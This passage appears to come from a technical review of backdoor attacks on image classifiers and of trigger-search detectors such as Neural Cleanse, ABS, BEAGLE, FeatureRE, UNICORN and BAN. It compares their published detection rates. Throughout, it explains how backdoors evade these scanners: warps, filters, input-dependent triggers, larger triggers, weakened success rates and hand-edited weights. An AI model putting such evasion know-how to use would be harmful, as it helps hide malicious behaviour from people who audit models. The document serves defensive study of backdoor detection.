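The formula cannot represent many filters because it can never increase contrast. Suppose the same pixel has a brightness of 40 in one image and 50 in another. After the formula mixes both with the same pattern, the two values are at most 10 apart. A filter that increases contrast moves them further apart. Rounding can also do this. If an attacker rounds every brightness to the nearest multiple of 32, then 40 becomes 32 and 50 becomes 64.

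The formula can't describe warps either, for a different reason. WaNet, the best-known warping attack, enlarges a small grid of random shifts into a smooth field of tiny ones and moves the image's pixels by those amounts. Each pixel's new value then depends on its neighbors. A shift of an eighth of a pixel turns a brightness of 40 into 60 if the neighbor is 200, but leaves it at 40 if the neighbor is also 40. The formula uses the pixel's own old value but not its neighbors', so it gives the same result in both cases.

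Input-dependent triggers have no common pattern for a defense to find. In one attack, IAD, a second neural network generates a new pattern for each image, and the backdoored model is trained to ignore patterns generated for other images. Another attack hides a string of text in each image as a slight disturbance that also differs from image to image.

Most of these triggers are practical only when the attacker can alter the digital image. An attacker can stick a patch on a stop sign, but a filter or warp has to change the whole scene. Reese and colleagues say this is why most backdoors in object detectors use patches.

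### When a faint pattern counts as large

Even when the formula fits a trigger exactly, the size penalty can be high. A watermark blended into a 32×32 image at 20% strength changes a pixel by only 12 brightness steps where the two pictures differ by 60, which is hard to notice. But its mask covers all 1,024 pixels and adds up to about 205, compared with 16 for a solid 4×4 square. In the traffic-sign network released with the Neural Cleanse code, the median mask size was about 64, so a perfect reconstruction of the watermark would make the target class look unusually hard to reach.

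The penalty depends on strength as well as area, so the same watermark at 2% strength would count as small, if the network responded to something that faint.

The search may also find a trigger smaller than the attacker's. In *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained 60 networks to respond to random noise blended over the whole image at 20% strength, as in the example, and Neural Cleanse flagged 59 of them. Xu and colleagues don't explain this result, but part of the noise was probably enough to activate the backdoor, much as small substitutes worked for large white squares in the original Neural Cleanse tests.

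### The same scanners on different triggers

*BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) tested several scanners on five kinds of backdoor. For each kind they mixed 20 backdoored networks with 20 clean ones, so guessing would be right about half the time. The table gives the share of networks each scanner classified correctly.

| Scanner | Patch, affects all classes | Patch, affects one class | Nashville filter | Toaster filter | Warp (WaNet) |
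|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 88% | 53% | 55% | 45% | 65% |
| ABS, searching for patches | 93% | 83% | 68% | 58% | 65% |
| ABS, searching for filters | 80% | 58% | 90% | 60% | 55% |
| BEAGLE | 98% | 90% | 93% | 88% | 95% |

Neural Cleanse did well only on the first kind. It scored 53% on patches that affect one class, and the trigger's form doesn't explain that result because those triggers were also small polygons. The number of classes affected may also explain some of the drop on filters, since Cheng and colleagues describe their larger set of filter backdoors from the same competition as affecting only one class.

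The filter search in ABS worked on the Nashville filter but not on the Toaster filter. ABS uses a single linear formula for all filters, and Cheng and colleagues think filters may be too varied for one formula to describe.

Neural Cleanse and ABS both failed on one network with a WaNet backdoor. Neural Cleanse found a pattern that changed the predictions, but it was as large as the natural features of the target class, so it didn't stand out. The filter search in ABS found a transformation that worked on only 20% of images.

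Cheng and colleagues also tested ABS on seven more elaborate attacks. On CIFAR-10, it missed the backdoor in 9 of 30 networks with blended triggers, 25 of 30 triggered by warped images, and 29 of 30 triggered by waves across the image. It raised at most one false alarm per test, so nearly all of its errors were missed backdoors.

Results for one kind of trigger can vary a lot between studies. On CIFAR-10 networks with wave triggers, Tang and colleagues found ABS 96% accurate, while Cheng and colleagues found it no better than chance. The studies may have used different wave strengths or ABS settings, and readers can't check either when a paper reports only the attack's name and a detection rate.

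### Learning from captured triggers

BEAGLE's scanners did much better, but unlike the others, they are built using a few images that carry real triggers, captured from attacks on other networks. BEAGLE separates each image into a clean image and a trigger, then builds a scanner for triggers of that kind. For the comparison in the table, it learned from three backdoored networks per kind of attack.

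For patches, BEAGLE replaces the usual preference for small masks with a preference for masks of a typical size. In one set of competition networks, the captured polygons averaged about 1,317 pixels. The new scanner applied no penalty to masks between 1,033 and 1,600 pixels and a steep one outside that range. When Cheng and colleagues added such rules to Neural Cleanse, its false alarms on 552 clean networks fell from 85 to 21, but it missed 16 of the 92 backdoored networks instead of 7.

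For filters and warps, BEAGLE computes each new pixel as a weighted sum of the old pixel and its eight neighbors, plus a constant. The weights can differ across the image, so this formula describes small warps well. For example, moving part of an image by half a pixel amounts to averaging each pixel with the one next to it.

BEAGLE's trigger description has about 30,000 adjustable numbers for a 32×32 color image, which makes it easier to find triggers in clean networks too. In the WaNet test on CIFAR-10, using this description in ABS raised the average success rate of the triggers it found from 20% to 80% in clean networks and from 42% to 94% in backdoored ones. ABS flags a network when the success rate reaches 88%, so it could still tell most clean networks from backdoored ones, but the margin was narrow.

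BEAGLE therefore replaces the assumption that triggers are small with the assumption that the next attack resembles one that somebody has already caught. Competitors in TrojAI had a similar advantage. According to Cheng and colleagues, the organizers announced the triggers' types, sizes and possible positions before each round, and teams configured their scanners to match. The scores of about 0.9 in those rounds may overstate how well the same scanners would do against an unfamiliar trigger.

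### FeatureRE: looking for the trigger inside the network

A warp changes the pixels of every image differently, but if the backdoor works on all images, the warped images must have something in common in the network's later layers. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea in a method called FeatureRE.

FeatureRE divides the network into two parts, usually at the last convolutional layer. The first part, A, turns an image x into a list of internal features, a = A(x). The second part, B, turns the features into class scores. For each suspected target class t, FeatureRE looks for a mask m and a pattern p that minimize

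ℓ(t, B((1 − m)a + mp))

This is the Neural Cleanse objective applied to features instead of pixels. The mask picks out a small group of features, the pattern sets them to fixed values, and the other features keep whatever values the image gives them. Wang, Mei and colleagues call the set of all feature lists with these fixed values a hyperplane. In three dimensions, for example, fixing one coordinate leaves a flat plane. (Fixing more than one coordinate leaves something smaller than a hyperplane in the strict sense, but the idea is the same.)

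A clean network also has features that favor each class, so some choice of m and p will nearly always work. The method therefore requires that a real change to the image can produce the pattern. Alongside the mask, it trains a small image-editing network, F, that turns clean images into triggered ones, and takes p from the average features of those images. The search has three limits:

- The edited image must stay close to the original.
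- The selected features must have nearly the same values in all edited images.
- The mask may cover at most 5% of the features.

FeatureRE reports a backdoor if the reconstructed pattern sends more than 80% of inputs to the target class.

FeatureRE's developers compared it with K-Arm on CIFAR-10, using 20 backdoored and 20 clean networks per attack. K-Arm classified every network correctly when the trigger was a patch, but its accuracy was 50% for filters, 73% for warps and 55% for input-dependent triggers. FeatureRE's accuracy was 98% for patches and between 93% and 95% for the other three trigger types.

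FeatureRE assumes that the trigger is small and nearly constant in the network's features, rather than small in the image. When Wang, Mei and colleagues tested an attacker who trains the network to mix the backdoor's features with ordinary ones, FeatureRE's accuracy fell to 65%. The mixing also lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary inputs by about 7 percentage points and the attack's success rate by about 6, a noticeable loss for the attacker.

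### UNICORN: learning how to describe the trigger

Some triggers look large only because we describe images pixel by pixel. A faint wave added to a 32×32 image changes all 1,024 pixels, but if we describe the image as a sum of waves of different frequencies, the same trigger changes only one or two numbers.

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, build this into the search. They write a triggered image as

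x' = φ⁻¹((1 − m)φ(x) + mΔ)

The function φ converts the image into another representation, the mask and pattern change it there, and φ⁻¹ converts the result back into pixels. If φ leaves the image unchanged, this is the ordinary patch formula. If φ converts the image to frequencies, a small mask can produce a wave across the image.

The defender doesn't know which description the attacker's trigger fits, so UNICORN learns φ along with the mask and pattern. It uses one neural network for φ and another for its inverse, and requires that applying φ and then the inverse to an image changes it very little. It also limits the mask's size in the new description and requires the triggered image to look similar to the original.

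These limits aren't enough, because two flexible neural networks can find many changes that fool even a classifier with no backdoor. UNICORN therefore adds a condition on the classifier's internal features. When a small share of a triggered image's features (10% by default) is combined with the remaining features of clean images, the classifier must still predict the target class. This condition assumes that a backdoor overrides the ordinary content of an image, which an accidental trigger may not do.

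UNICORN reconstructed triggers for eight attacks, including patches, blends, waves, filters, warps and reduced color depth. On average, the reconstructed triggers worked on 95.6% of images. This figure doesn't measure what share of backdoored networks UNICORN detects, or how often it finds equally good triggers in clean networks.

### Two methods that don't describe the trigger

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) object in *Universal Post-Training Reverse-Engineering Defense Against Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that UNICORN requires a lot of computation, because it may need two extra neural networks for every class it checks. For backdoors that affect only one source class, a 10-class network has 90 pairs of source and target classes to check.

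Their own method, CEPA, lets every image have its own change. For an image x with a change δₓ, it minimizes the average of

−log pₜ(x + δₓ) + λ‖h(x + δₓ) − h(x) − μ‖²

where pₜ is the probability of the suspected class and h gives the features at some inner layer. The first term pushes each image into the suspected class. The second requires all the changes to shift the features by about the same amount, μ. A backdoored class should allow a large shift that is nearly the same for every image. CEPA has no limit on how many pixels may change.

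Li and colleagues tested one clean network and four backdoored networks, each with a different trigger. When they used the size of μ at an early layer, the target class had an anomaly index of 27 for a patch and about 7 for a warp, a blended picture and a faint chessboard, all above the usual threshold of 2. At a later layer, the chessboard's index was only 0.2 to 0.3. They suggest checking several layers and raising an alarm if any index reaches 2, but this rule would have flagged the clean network, because one of its four indexes was 2.02. A scan took about two hours, compared with about 20 minutes to train the network.

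BAN disturbs the network's weights instead of searching for an input change. It multiplies each neuron's weights and bias by numbers close to 1, changing them by up to 30% on CIFAR-10, and chooses the changes that cause the most errors on clean images. These errors should spread over many classes if the network is clean, but many should land in the target class if it is backdoored, because a backdoored network already has a shortcut to that class.

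This effect varied a lot from run to run, so Xu and colleagues added a second step. They look for a mask that separates the features the network needs for correct answers from its other features, then have the disturbed network classify images using only the other features. In a test on simple four-layer networks, this sent 3,607 of 5,000 clean images to the target class in a backdoored network, compared with 419 in a clean network.

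BAN is fast because it doesn't have to try each class in turn. It took about 56 seconds per network on CIFAR-10, compared with 298 for FeatureRE. However, BAN doesn't reconstruct a trigger, so the user learns that the network has a backdoor but not what activates it.

### How the newer methods compare

Xu and colleagues tested these methods, except CEPA, on CIFAR-10 networks with three designs. They also tested BTI-DBF, another method that works with internal features, after correcting a flaw they had found in it. The table shows how many of 60 networks each method flagged.

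| Networks | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF, corrected | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 10 | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| 3×3 patch | 56 | 46 | 49 | 53 | 59 |
| Blended noise | 59 | 48 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 34 | 47 | 55 | 48 | 59 |
| Reduced color depth | 9 | 33 | 40 | 50 | 58 |
| Input-dependent (IAD) | 0 | 37 | 44 | 54 | 59 |

FeatureRE and UNICORN found many backdoors that Neural Cleanse missed, but they were worse at finding simple patches and raised false alarms. Xu and colleagues suggest that the newer methods look for features that differ strongly from ordinary ones. Warps and input-dependent triggers produce such features, while a small patch produces weaker ones.

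Before the correction, BTI-DBF had an extreme form of this problem. On one network design, it flagged 19 of 20 networks with input-dependent triggers and all 20 with triggers that reduce color depth, but only 5 of 20 with patch triggers and none of the 20 with blended-noise triggers. Its feature mask had no size penalty, so the mask could grow to cover nearly all the features and leave nothing to identify as the backdoor. After a penalty was added, it flagged at least 18 of 20 networks for both patch and blended-noise triggers.

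The results for FeatureRE and UNICORN are much weaker than their developers' own, which Reese and colleagues give in their January 2026 report as 93% accuracy for FeatureRE and 95.6% trigger success for UNICORN. The settings may be part of the reason. Xu and colleagues changed the defaults for both because, they report, FeatureRE's failed even on patches and UNICORN's flagged every network, including the clean ones. The developers might have chosen better values, but a defender who doesn't know whether a network has a backdoor would face the same choice.

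BAN had the best results overall, though its own developers ran the test. It also detected all 20 networks with a backdoor called SSDT, which combines input-dependent triggers with a single source class. Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN detected none of them.

### How much the trigger's form explains

Neural Cleanse found between 0 and 59 of 60 backdoors in these tests, depending on the attack. All the networks had learned their backdoors in training. The number of pixels a trigger changes is a poor predictor of whether a search will find it. Noise over the whole image was the easiest trigger for Neural Cleanse to find, slightly easier than a 3×3 patch. It matters more whether a single change, applied the same way to every image, can activate the backdoor while being smaller than any change that works for a clean class. Such a change evidently existed for the blended noise but not for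 the input-dependent triggers.

Even these tests don't completely isolate the effect of the trigger's form, because some attacks also change how the network learns the trigger. According to Abad and colleagues, WaNet warps 10% of the training images and gives them the target label. It warps another 20% with added noise but keeps their correct labels, which teaches the network to ignore warps that only resemble the trigger. IAD does something similar with patterns made for other images. Both attacks therefore combine an unusual trigger with a stricter backdoor, and Zhu and colleagues showed with an ordinary patch that strictness alone can defeat Neural Cleanse.

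The clearest evidence on trigger size is still the original Neural Cleanse test on traffic signs, which enlarged only the white square used as the trigger. The method failed once the square covered more than about 19% of the image. If Neural Cleanse misses a hand-edited backdoor whose trigger covers a quarter of the image, size alone could explain the failure.

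## Hand-edited backdoors tested against Neural Cleanse

The best-known test of a trigger search on hand-edited networks is in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, which Hong and colleagues released in 2021 and published in revised form at NeurIPS in 2022. They report that their backdoors can evade Neural Cleanse. An appendix compares poisoned and edited networks with the same kinds of trigger. That experiment used a different trigger search, but it is better evidence on whether the method of installing a backdoor matters.

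### The edited networks

A trained network usually has many neurons that contribute little to its answers. Hong and colleagues change the weights around some of these neurons so that the neurons respond strongly to the trigger and pass the signal on to the target class. On ordinary images they stay mostly inactive, so the network works about as well as before.

The experiments covered four datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), photographed house numbers (SVHN), faces (PubFig) and small pictures of objects (CIFAR-10). The networks ranged from small fully connected ones, in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer, to large convolutional ones, which slide small filters across the image.

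Most of the triggers were 4×4 patches in the lower right corner: a solid square, a checkerboard or a block of random pixels. The corners of an image had little effect on the face network, because its training photos had no faces there, so Hong and colleagues used a watermark as its trigger.

All the edited backdoors had attack success rates of at least 96%, and the edits lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about 3 percentage points at most. Hong and colleagues also trained poisoned counterparts, with triggers in 5% to 20% of the training images. They include these counterparts in several later comparisons but don't mention them when describing the Neural Cleanse test.

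### Larger triggers and weaker backdoors

Hong and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on hand-edited MNIST networks with checkerboard triggers. They ran it five times on each network, using its developers' settings, and reported the average detection rate. The 2021 version of the paper, which has the fullest account, describes two ways to evade Neural Cleanse, both of which change the backdoor rather than the editing technique.

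One way to hide a hand-edited backdoor from Neural Cleanse is to enlarge the trigger. With checkerboard triggers larger than 12×12 pixels, Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor at most 10% of the time. The attack success rate stayed above 98%, and accuracy on ordinary digits stayed above 94%.

The attacker can also evade detection by letting the backdoor fail more often. With an 8×8 trigger, detection fell to zero once the attack success rate was down to 93%. With a 4×4 trigger, the success rate had to fall much further, and the backdoor that Hong and colleagues describe worked on only 52% of triggered images. If it started at 98% to 100%, like their other MNIST backdoors, it lost 46 to 48 percentage points.

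Hong and colleagues say this second approach sacrifices 10% to 30% of the attack's success, but neither example fits that range. A success rate of 93% is 7 points below perfect, and 52% is 48 points below. The loss evidently depends a lot on the size of the trigger. A backdoor that works half the time could still be useful to an attacker who can try again with another image, but it is much weaker than the attack in the paper's headline results.

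The detection rates are also less precise than they look. Five runs on one network can only give a rate of 0%, 20%, 40% and so on, so "at most 10%" means either no detections or an average over several networks. If the true detection rate were 45%, all five runs would still miss the backdoor about 5% of the time. Repeated runs on the same network also show only how much the search varies, not whether it would do better on another edited network.

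Hong and colleagues used very small networks. Their MNIST network has one hidden layer of 32 neurons and about 25,000 weights and biases. Wang and colleagues had used a four-layer convolutional network for the same dataset.

### What trigger size alone would predict

Neural Cleanse had already failed on large triggers in poisoned networks. For MNIST, Wang and colleagues could detect triggers covering up to 18% of the image. A 12×12 patch covers 144 of the 784 pixels, or 18.4%, and a 13×13 patch covers 21.6%. So the edited backdoors became hard to detect at almost the same trigger size as the poisoned ones.

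That makes trigger size the obvious explanation, though the match could be partly a coincidence. Wang and colleagues' standard trigger was a solid white square, and MNIST digits sit on a black background. If the checkerboard was black and white, about half of its pixels would match the background wherever it didn't overlap the digit, so a 12×12 checkerboard would change only about 72 pixels, or 9% of the image. By this count, the edited backdoors evaded detection with triggers about half the size of the largest poisoned trigger that Neural Cleanse detected, which might mean that editing helped. The two studies also used different networks, so comparing them can't show whether it did.

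MNIST was also a favorable dataset for evading the search this way. Hong and colleagues write that they chose it because the original work had its highest success rate there, but it also had the lowest size limit of the three datasets for which Wang and colleagues report a limit.

Lowering the backdoor's success rate creates a similar problem, because Neural Cleanse searches for a mask that works on at least 99% of images. A poisoned backdoor with a 93% success rate would create the same problem.

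Poisoned backdoors with lower success rates would have been easy to make for comparison. In the 2021 version of their paper, Hong and colleagues show that the success rate of poisoned CIFAR-10 backdoors drops when they use fewer poisoned images.

A defender could also lower the threshold to, say, 90%. Wang and colleagues found that the choice of threshold made little difference to detection, but all their main backdoors worked at least 97% of the time. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch a backdoor that works 52% of the time would be riskier, because many clean classes probably have small patches that work half the time.

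A fair test would also have included poisoned networks with the same design, checkerboard triggers and success rates. If Neural Cleanse detected the poisoned 14×14 trigger but missed the edited one, the way the backdoor was installed would matter. If it missed both, the size of the trigger would be enough to explain the result.

Hong and colleagues partly share this reading. In the 2021 version, they conclude that defenses consider too limited an attacker, and that slightly different attack settings can evade them "without complex techniques". The test supports that conclusion, but not the broader claim in the 2022 introduction that existing defenses are vulnerable to direct edits because their designers had poisoning in mind.

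Editing the weights alone may not have been enough to evade Neural Cleanse. Hong and colleagues present larger triggers and lower success rates as ways to escape detection, which implies that Neural Cleanse more often found edited backdoors that had smaller triggers and were fully effective.

### The same triggers, installed both ways

The experiment in the appendix holds the trigger's size and pattern largely fixed. Hong and colleagues tested whether edited networks also respond to patterns the attacker never intended, as Sun and colleagues had found for poisoned ones. They used 100 steps of gradient search to change each of 16 test images so that the network misclassified it. They cut 4×4 patches from the results, pasted them onto the whole test set, and measured how often the network chose the target class. For the convolutional networks, they added a denoiser, as in the original study,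 to keep the search from settling on changes too faint to see.

| Dataset | Network | Trigger | Poisoned: success of reconstructed patches | Edited: success of reconstructed patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Fully connected | Square | 97% | 19% |
| SVHN | Fully connected | Checkerboard | 84% | 18% |
| SVHN | Fully connected | Random | 70% | 19% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | Square | 44% | 13% |
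| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | Checkerboard | 65% | 13% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | Random | 91% | 13% |
| SVHN | Convolutional | Checkerboard | 47% | 23% |
| SVHN | Convolutional | Random | 44% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | Checkerboard | 18% | 16% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | Random | 14% | 15% |

A patch with no effect would score about 10% on CIFAR-10, because a tenth of the test images already belong to the target class. The patches from edited networks scored only slightly higher.

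In every row for the fully connected networks, the reconstructed patches worked much more often in the poisoned networks than in the edited ones. The average success rates were 75% and 16%. The strength of the original backdoors doesn't seem to explain this gap. According to the 2021 version, the attackers' own triggers worked on 93% to 100% of images in the poisoned SVHN networks of this type and on 96% to 100% in the edited ones.

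The result is weaker for the convolutional networks. On SVHN, the patches from poisoned networks worked about twice as often as those from edited ones. On CIFAR-10 there was almost no difference, but the search failed on both kinds of network, so this doesn't show that edited backdoors are as easy to reconstruct as poisoned ones.

The triggers in the CIFAR-10 convolutional rows probably weren't identical either, because Hong and colleagues tuned the edited backdoor's trigger to the network.

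The paper's text doesn't match these figures well. Hong and colleagues write that, for all the models they examined, patches from poisoned networks worked about 97% of the time and patches from edited ones about 19%. Those are the rates for the SVHN square, the most favorable case. Across the fully connected networks, the rates for poisoned networks range from 44% to 97%.

For the SVHN convolutional networks, the text instead appears to understate the gap between poisoned and edited networks. It gives about 27% for poisoned networks and 23% for edited ones, while the table gives 47% and 44% for the poisoned networks. Both versions of the paper contain this mismatch. The table is probably more reliable, since it lists each network separately.

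This is still the best evidence in the paper that hand-editing itself can make a trigger harder to reconstruct, but the search was not Neural Cleanse. It changed each image separately instead of looking for one pattern that works on all images, and it did not penalize the size of the change. The testers also knew to cut out 4×4 patches. A search that optimizes one small patch over many images might still detect an edited backdoor that resists this method.

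The poisoned networks may also have been unusually easy to detect, because Hong and colleagues poisoned at least 5% of the training data. *Pick your Poison* reports that backdoors are harder to detect when the attacker poisons fewer images, so results for a lightly poisoned network might fall between the two columns.

### Where small changes to an image lead

In a related experiment with more networks, Hong and colleagues trained 20 clean networks on SVHN and 20 on CIFAR-10, each from a different random start. For each dataset, they installed backdoors in ten networks by poisoning and in the other ten by editing. They then made adversarial examples from the whole test set and recorded which wrong classes the networks chose.

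Even without the trigger, the poisoned networks chose the target class more often than other classes. The edited networks had no such bias. This difference bears on the search assumption, which is that gradients can lead from ordinary images to the backdoor. In the poisoned networks, small steps meant only to cause an error tended to end up in the target class, so a search aimed at that class has a head start that it apparently lacks in the edited networks.

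The edited networks were also better at resisting adversarial examples, as the table shows. Each range covers the triggers that Hong and colleagues tested.

| Dataset | Network | Poisoned: accuracy on adversarial examples | Edited: accuracy on adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected | 82% | 88–90% |
| SVHN | Fully connected | 13% | 37–39% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 17% | 37–38% |
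| SVHN | Convolutional | 7% | 11–14% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 15% | 61–62% |

Hong and colleagues warn that this could give a user a false sense of security. It also makes the reconstruction results harder to explain. The adversarial examples and the reconstructed patches both came from gradient searches. If something about the edited networks weakens or misdirects gradients in general, both searches would do badly, even if the edited backdoor responds to as many patterns as a poisoned one.

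The table has no figures for the original clean networks, which would help explain the difference. If those networks were as resistant as the edited ones, the difference would arise because poisoning made the other networks more fragile. If they were as fragile as the poisoned ones, the edits must have changed how the networks respond to small disturbances, and a defender might do better with a search that relies less on gradients from clean images.

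### The sharp-minimum explanation

Hong and colleagues suggest that poisoned and edited backdoors differ because they create different minima in the loss. Training on poisoned data makes the network learn a strong association between the trigger and the target class, and they think this creates a large local minimum that a search can easily find. They think an edit creates only a sharp minimum, which a gradient search will probably miss.

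The idea is plausible, since Neural Cleanse did much worse when Zhu and colleagues made the output of trained networks change more steeply around a patch trigger. But they studied backdoors installed by poisoning or by manipulating the training loss, so their results don't show whether the same is true of direct edits.

To test their explanation, Hong and colleagues measured curvature, or how quickly the slope of the loss changes. In a simple one-dimensional valley, the loss is ½hx², where x is the distance from the bottom and h is the curvature. The loss rises by 1 at a distance of 1 when h = 2 and at a distance of 0.1 when h = 200, so higher curvature means a sharper valley.

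A network has thousands or millions of weights, and the loss can curve differently in every direction. The Hessian matrix describes these curvatures, and its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) defines sharpness as this eigenvalue.

Hong and colleagues computed the value on random sets of 128 images and repeated this 100 times for each network. The table gives the averages and standard deviations for images with the trigger. All the networks were fully connected.

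| Dataset | Trigger | Poisoned | Edited | Poisoned average ÷ edited average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Square | 0.77 ± 1.27 | 0.01 ± 0.04 | 77 |
| MNIST | Checkerboard | 2.87 ± 0.92 | 0.75 ± 0.96 | 3.8 |
| SVHN | Square | 15.31 ± 9.35 | 17.91 ± 49.57 | 0.85 |
| SVHN | Checkerboard | 33.03 ± 16.16 | 10.58 ± 27.83 | 3.12 |
| SVHN | Random | 10.40 ± 15.93 | 1.21 ± 17.82 | 8.60 |

Taken at face value, these results are evidence against the idea that edits create sharp minima. Smaller values mean a flatter minimum, and the edited networks have smaller averages in four of the five rows. Hong and colleagues write that the edited networks have smaller values "across the board", although they acknowledge that the two SVHN square networks are similar. They treat the smaller values as good for the attacker, because a defender who looks for high curvature would not find it.

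The measurement can't refute their explanation either, because the Hessian here describes how the loss changes with the weights, while a trigger search keeps the weights fixed and changes the image. A network can have a flat loss with respect to its weights and still respond only to a very precise trigger, or the reverse.

Low curvature may simply mean that the edited networks are very confident. If the loss is low when the network chooses the target class, its curvature with respect to that class's logit is p(1 − p), where p is the class's probability. This is about 0.01 at p = 0.99 and about 0.0001 at p = 0.9999. A backdoor that pushes the target's logit very high can therefore have about a hundred times less curvature even if images must match the trigger just as closely.

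The averages are also very noisy. In the last row, the edited network has an average of 1.21 and a standard deviation of 17.82. If none of the 100 measurements were negative, the standard deviation could be at most about 12, with one measurement of 121 and the rest zero. Some values must therefore be negative, probably because the software reports the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, which can be negative. Positive and negative values can cancel out, so a small average doesn't even show that the loss is flat.

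Hong and colleagues repeated the measurement after fine-tuning the networks (training them further on clean images). This raised the value on triggered images for four of the five edited networks, by up to 26 times. They suggest that fine-tuning a suspicious model first might make a curvature test more useful. But the ratios they print for these results range from 0.08 to 73 million, while dividing the averages in the same table gives ratios between 0.6 and 3.2.

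The searches may also have failed because the neurons that carry an edited backdoor output zero on clean images. In many networks, a neuron that outputs zero also passes back a gradient of zero, so a search that starts from clean images would get little or no information about those neurons. This could happen even if the area around the trigger is wide, because the loss is flat where the search starts.

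Hong and colleagues also use the fact that the edited neurons stay silent without the trigger to explain why fine-tuning on clean data barely changes their weights. In the 2021 version, the edited backdoors still worked on 88% to 100% of triggered images after fine-tuning, compared with 82% to 100% for the poisoned ones, a fairly small difference. Poisoned networks can also have neurons that respond only to the trigger, as Gu and colleagues found in their traffic-sign network, so silent neurons may not fully explain why trigger searches do worse on edited networks.

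A more direct test would measure how far a trigger can change before the backdoor stops working, as Zhu and colleagues did for trained backdoors. Running this test on poisoned and edited networks with the same trigger would show whether edited backdoors tolerate less change. Starting the search from many different patterns, rather than only from clean images, would help show whether the problem is a flat starting point.

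### Other detectors

Hong and colleagues also checked whether the edited weights look unusual. They plotted the weights of each layer in the SVHN fully connected networks, where their edits had changed the largest share of weights. The weights of the clean, poisoned and edited networks all closely followed a normal distribution, and they found it hard to tell the three networks apart.

This rules out only a simple test based on a layer's overall distribution of weights. That distribution doesn't show which neurons the weights connect, and a detector that uses this information might do better. Zhu and colleagues report that weight analysis won two of 11 rounds of the TrojAI competition and trigger inversion won the other nine. Those rounds used trained backdoors, so it is unclear how well the winning weight-analysis methods would detect hand-edited ones.

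Hong and colleagues ran one other detector, TrojanNetDetector (by a different Wang and colleagues), in a version that needs no clean images. It failed to flag the edited CIFAR-10 convolutional networks. Hong and colleagues give no result for poisoned networks in this test either, so the detector might have missed those too.

The paper cites ABS but does not test it, and it neither cites nor tests K-Arm. It is hard to predict how either defense would do. ABS can find a suspicious neuron even if that neuron is inactive on clean images, but it still needs gradients to reconstruct a trigger, and it could miss an edit that needs several neurons to act together.

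K-Arm uses the same basic search as Neural Cleanse, so flat gradients would affect it too, and giving a stuck search more time might not help. Its optional pre-screening step could also discard the target class if the edited networks favor that class as little on clean images as on adversarial examples.

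## Other direct edits, in image and language models

Hong and colleagues evaded Neural Cleanse with hand-edited networks, but only after they enlarged the trigger or let the backdoor fail more often. Two later attacks on image classifiers evaded it with patch triggers that worked at least 97% of the time. For one of these attacks, the researchers also ran Neural Cleanse on a poisoned network with the same trigger, a comparison that Hong and colleagues don't report.

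### The same patch, poisoned and edited

Qi and colleagues compared three CIFAR-10 classifiers of the same design. The first was clean, the second had a backdoor from poisoned training, and the third had a backdoor they inserted by replacing a thin slice of the network with a small trigger detector. Both backdoors used the same patch and the same target class, "bird".

In the poisoned network, Neural Cleanse reconstructed triggers that matched the real patch, with a mask size below 5. In the edited network, the masks were larger than 40 and looked somewhat like a bird. These triggers worked about as well on the clean network, so Neural Cleanse had found natural triggers for "bird" and missed the backdoor.

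This is the most direct evidence so far that the installation method can defeat the search, but it comes from one network of each kind, and Qi and colleagues give no detection rate. The edited backdoor was also slightly weaker. With the same settings, the attacker's patch worked on 100% of images in the poisoned network and 97.75% in the edited one, just below the 99% that Neural Cleanse normally requires. This difference may not matter, because the search can find a trigger that works better than the attacker's.

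Qi and colleagues explain the failure by splitting the gradient of the target class's logit into two parts:

gradient of the logit ≈ gradient through the slice + gradient through the rest of the network

On clean images, changing a pixel affects the "bird" logit much more through the rest of the network than through the slice. For example, brightening a pixel slightly might raise the logit by 0.5 through the rest of the network and by only 0.001 through the slice. The search then follows the ordinary features of birds and gets almost no information about the backdoor.

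This backdoor probably stayed hidden because the slice works separately from the rest of the network, whereas poisoned training lets the trigger and the ordinary features share neurons. The absence of training can't be the reason, because the slice learned to recognize the trigger by training on triggered images.

### An edit made without data

*Data Free Backdoor Attacks* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack, DFBA, that changes a few weights of a trained classifier without any further training or sample images. It had a 100% success rate on all ten combinations of dataset and network tested, and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than 3 percentage points.

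Neural Cleanse detected none of ten edited networks (five MNIST and five CIFAR-10). This sample is small enough that if the true detection rate were 26%, Neural Cleanse would still miss all ten about 5% of the time.

The attack works even with a small trigger. In a separate MNIST test, a 2×2 patch achieved a 100% success rate. When Cao and colleagues optimized a universal adversarial perturbation under the same conditions, it worked on only 9.84% of images, about the rate expected by chance with ten classes. The backdoor therefore seems to satisfy both the small-trigger and outlier assumptions, so the search assumption is probably the one that fails.

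Cao and colleagues give the same explanation. The neurons that carry the backdoor respond only to inputs very close to the trigger, so they stay inactive during Neural Cleanse's search. The backdoor activated on every triggered image and only once in about 185,000 tests on clean images across all ten combinations. This behavior is close to that of the hypothetical network that compares 16 pixels with stored values and ignores a partial match.

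Cao and colleagues also report that Neural Cleanse detects 100% of the networks edited by Hong and colleagues' method, a figure they took from a graph in the 2022 paper rather than from a new test. If they read the graph correctly, it confirms that the earlier edit did not evade Neural Cleanse by itself. Neural Cleanse would then have found some kinds of hand-edited backdoor every time and others never, so the design of the edit matters a great deal. It is less clear how much better DFBA evades Neural Cleanse than poisoning does, because Cao and colleagues did not test a poisoned network with the same trigger.

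### Backdoors that a search misses and pruning removes

In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested DFBA against nine methods for removing backdoors. The table shows results for seven of them, alongside those for an ordinary poisoned patch. Both backdoors had a 100% success rate on CIFAR-10 before removal was attempted.

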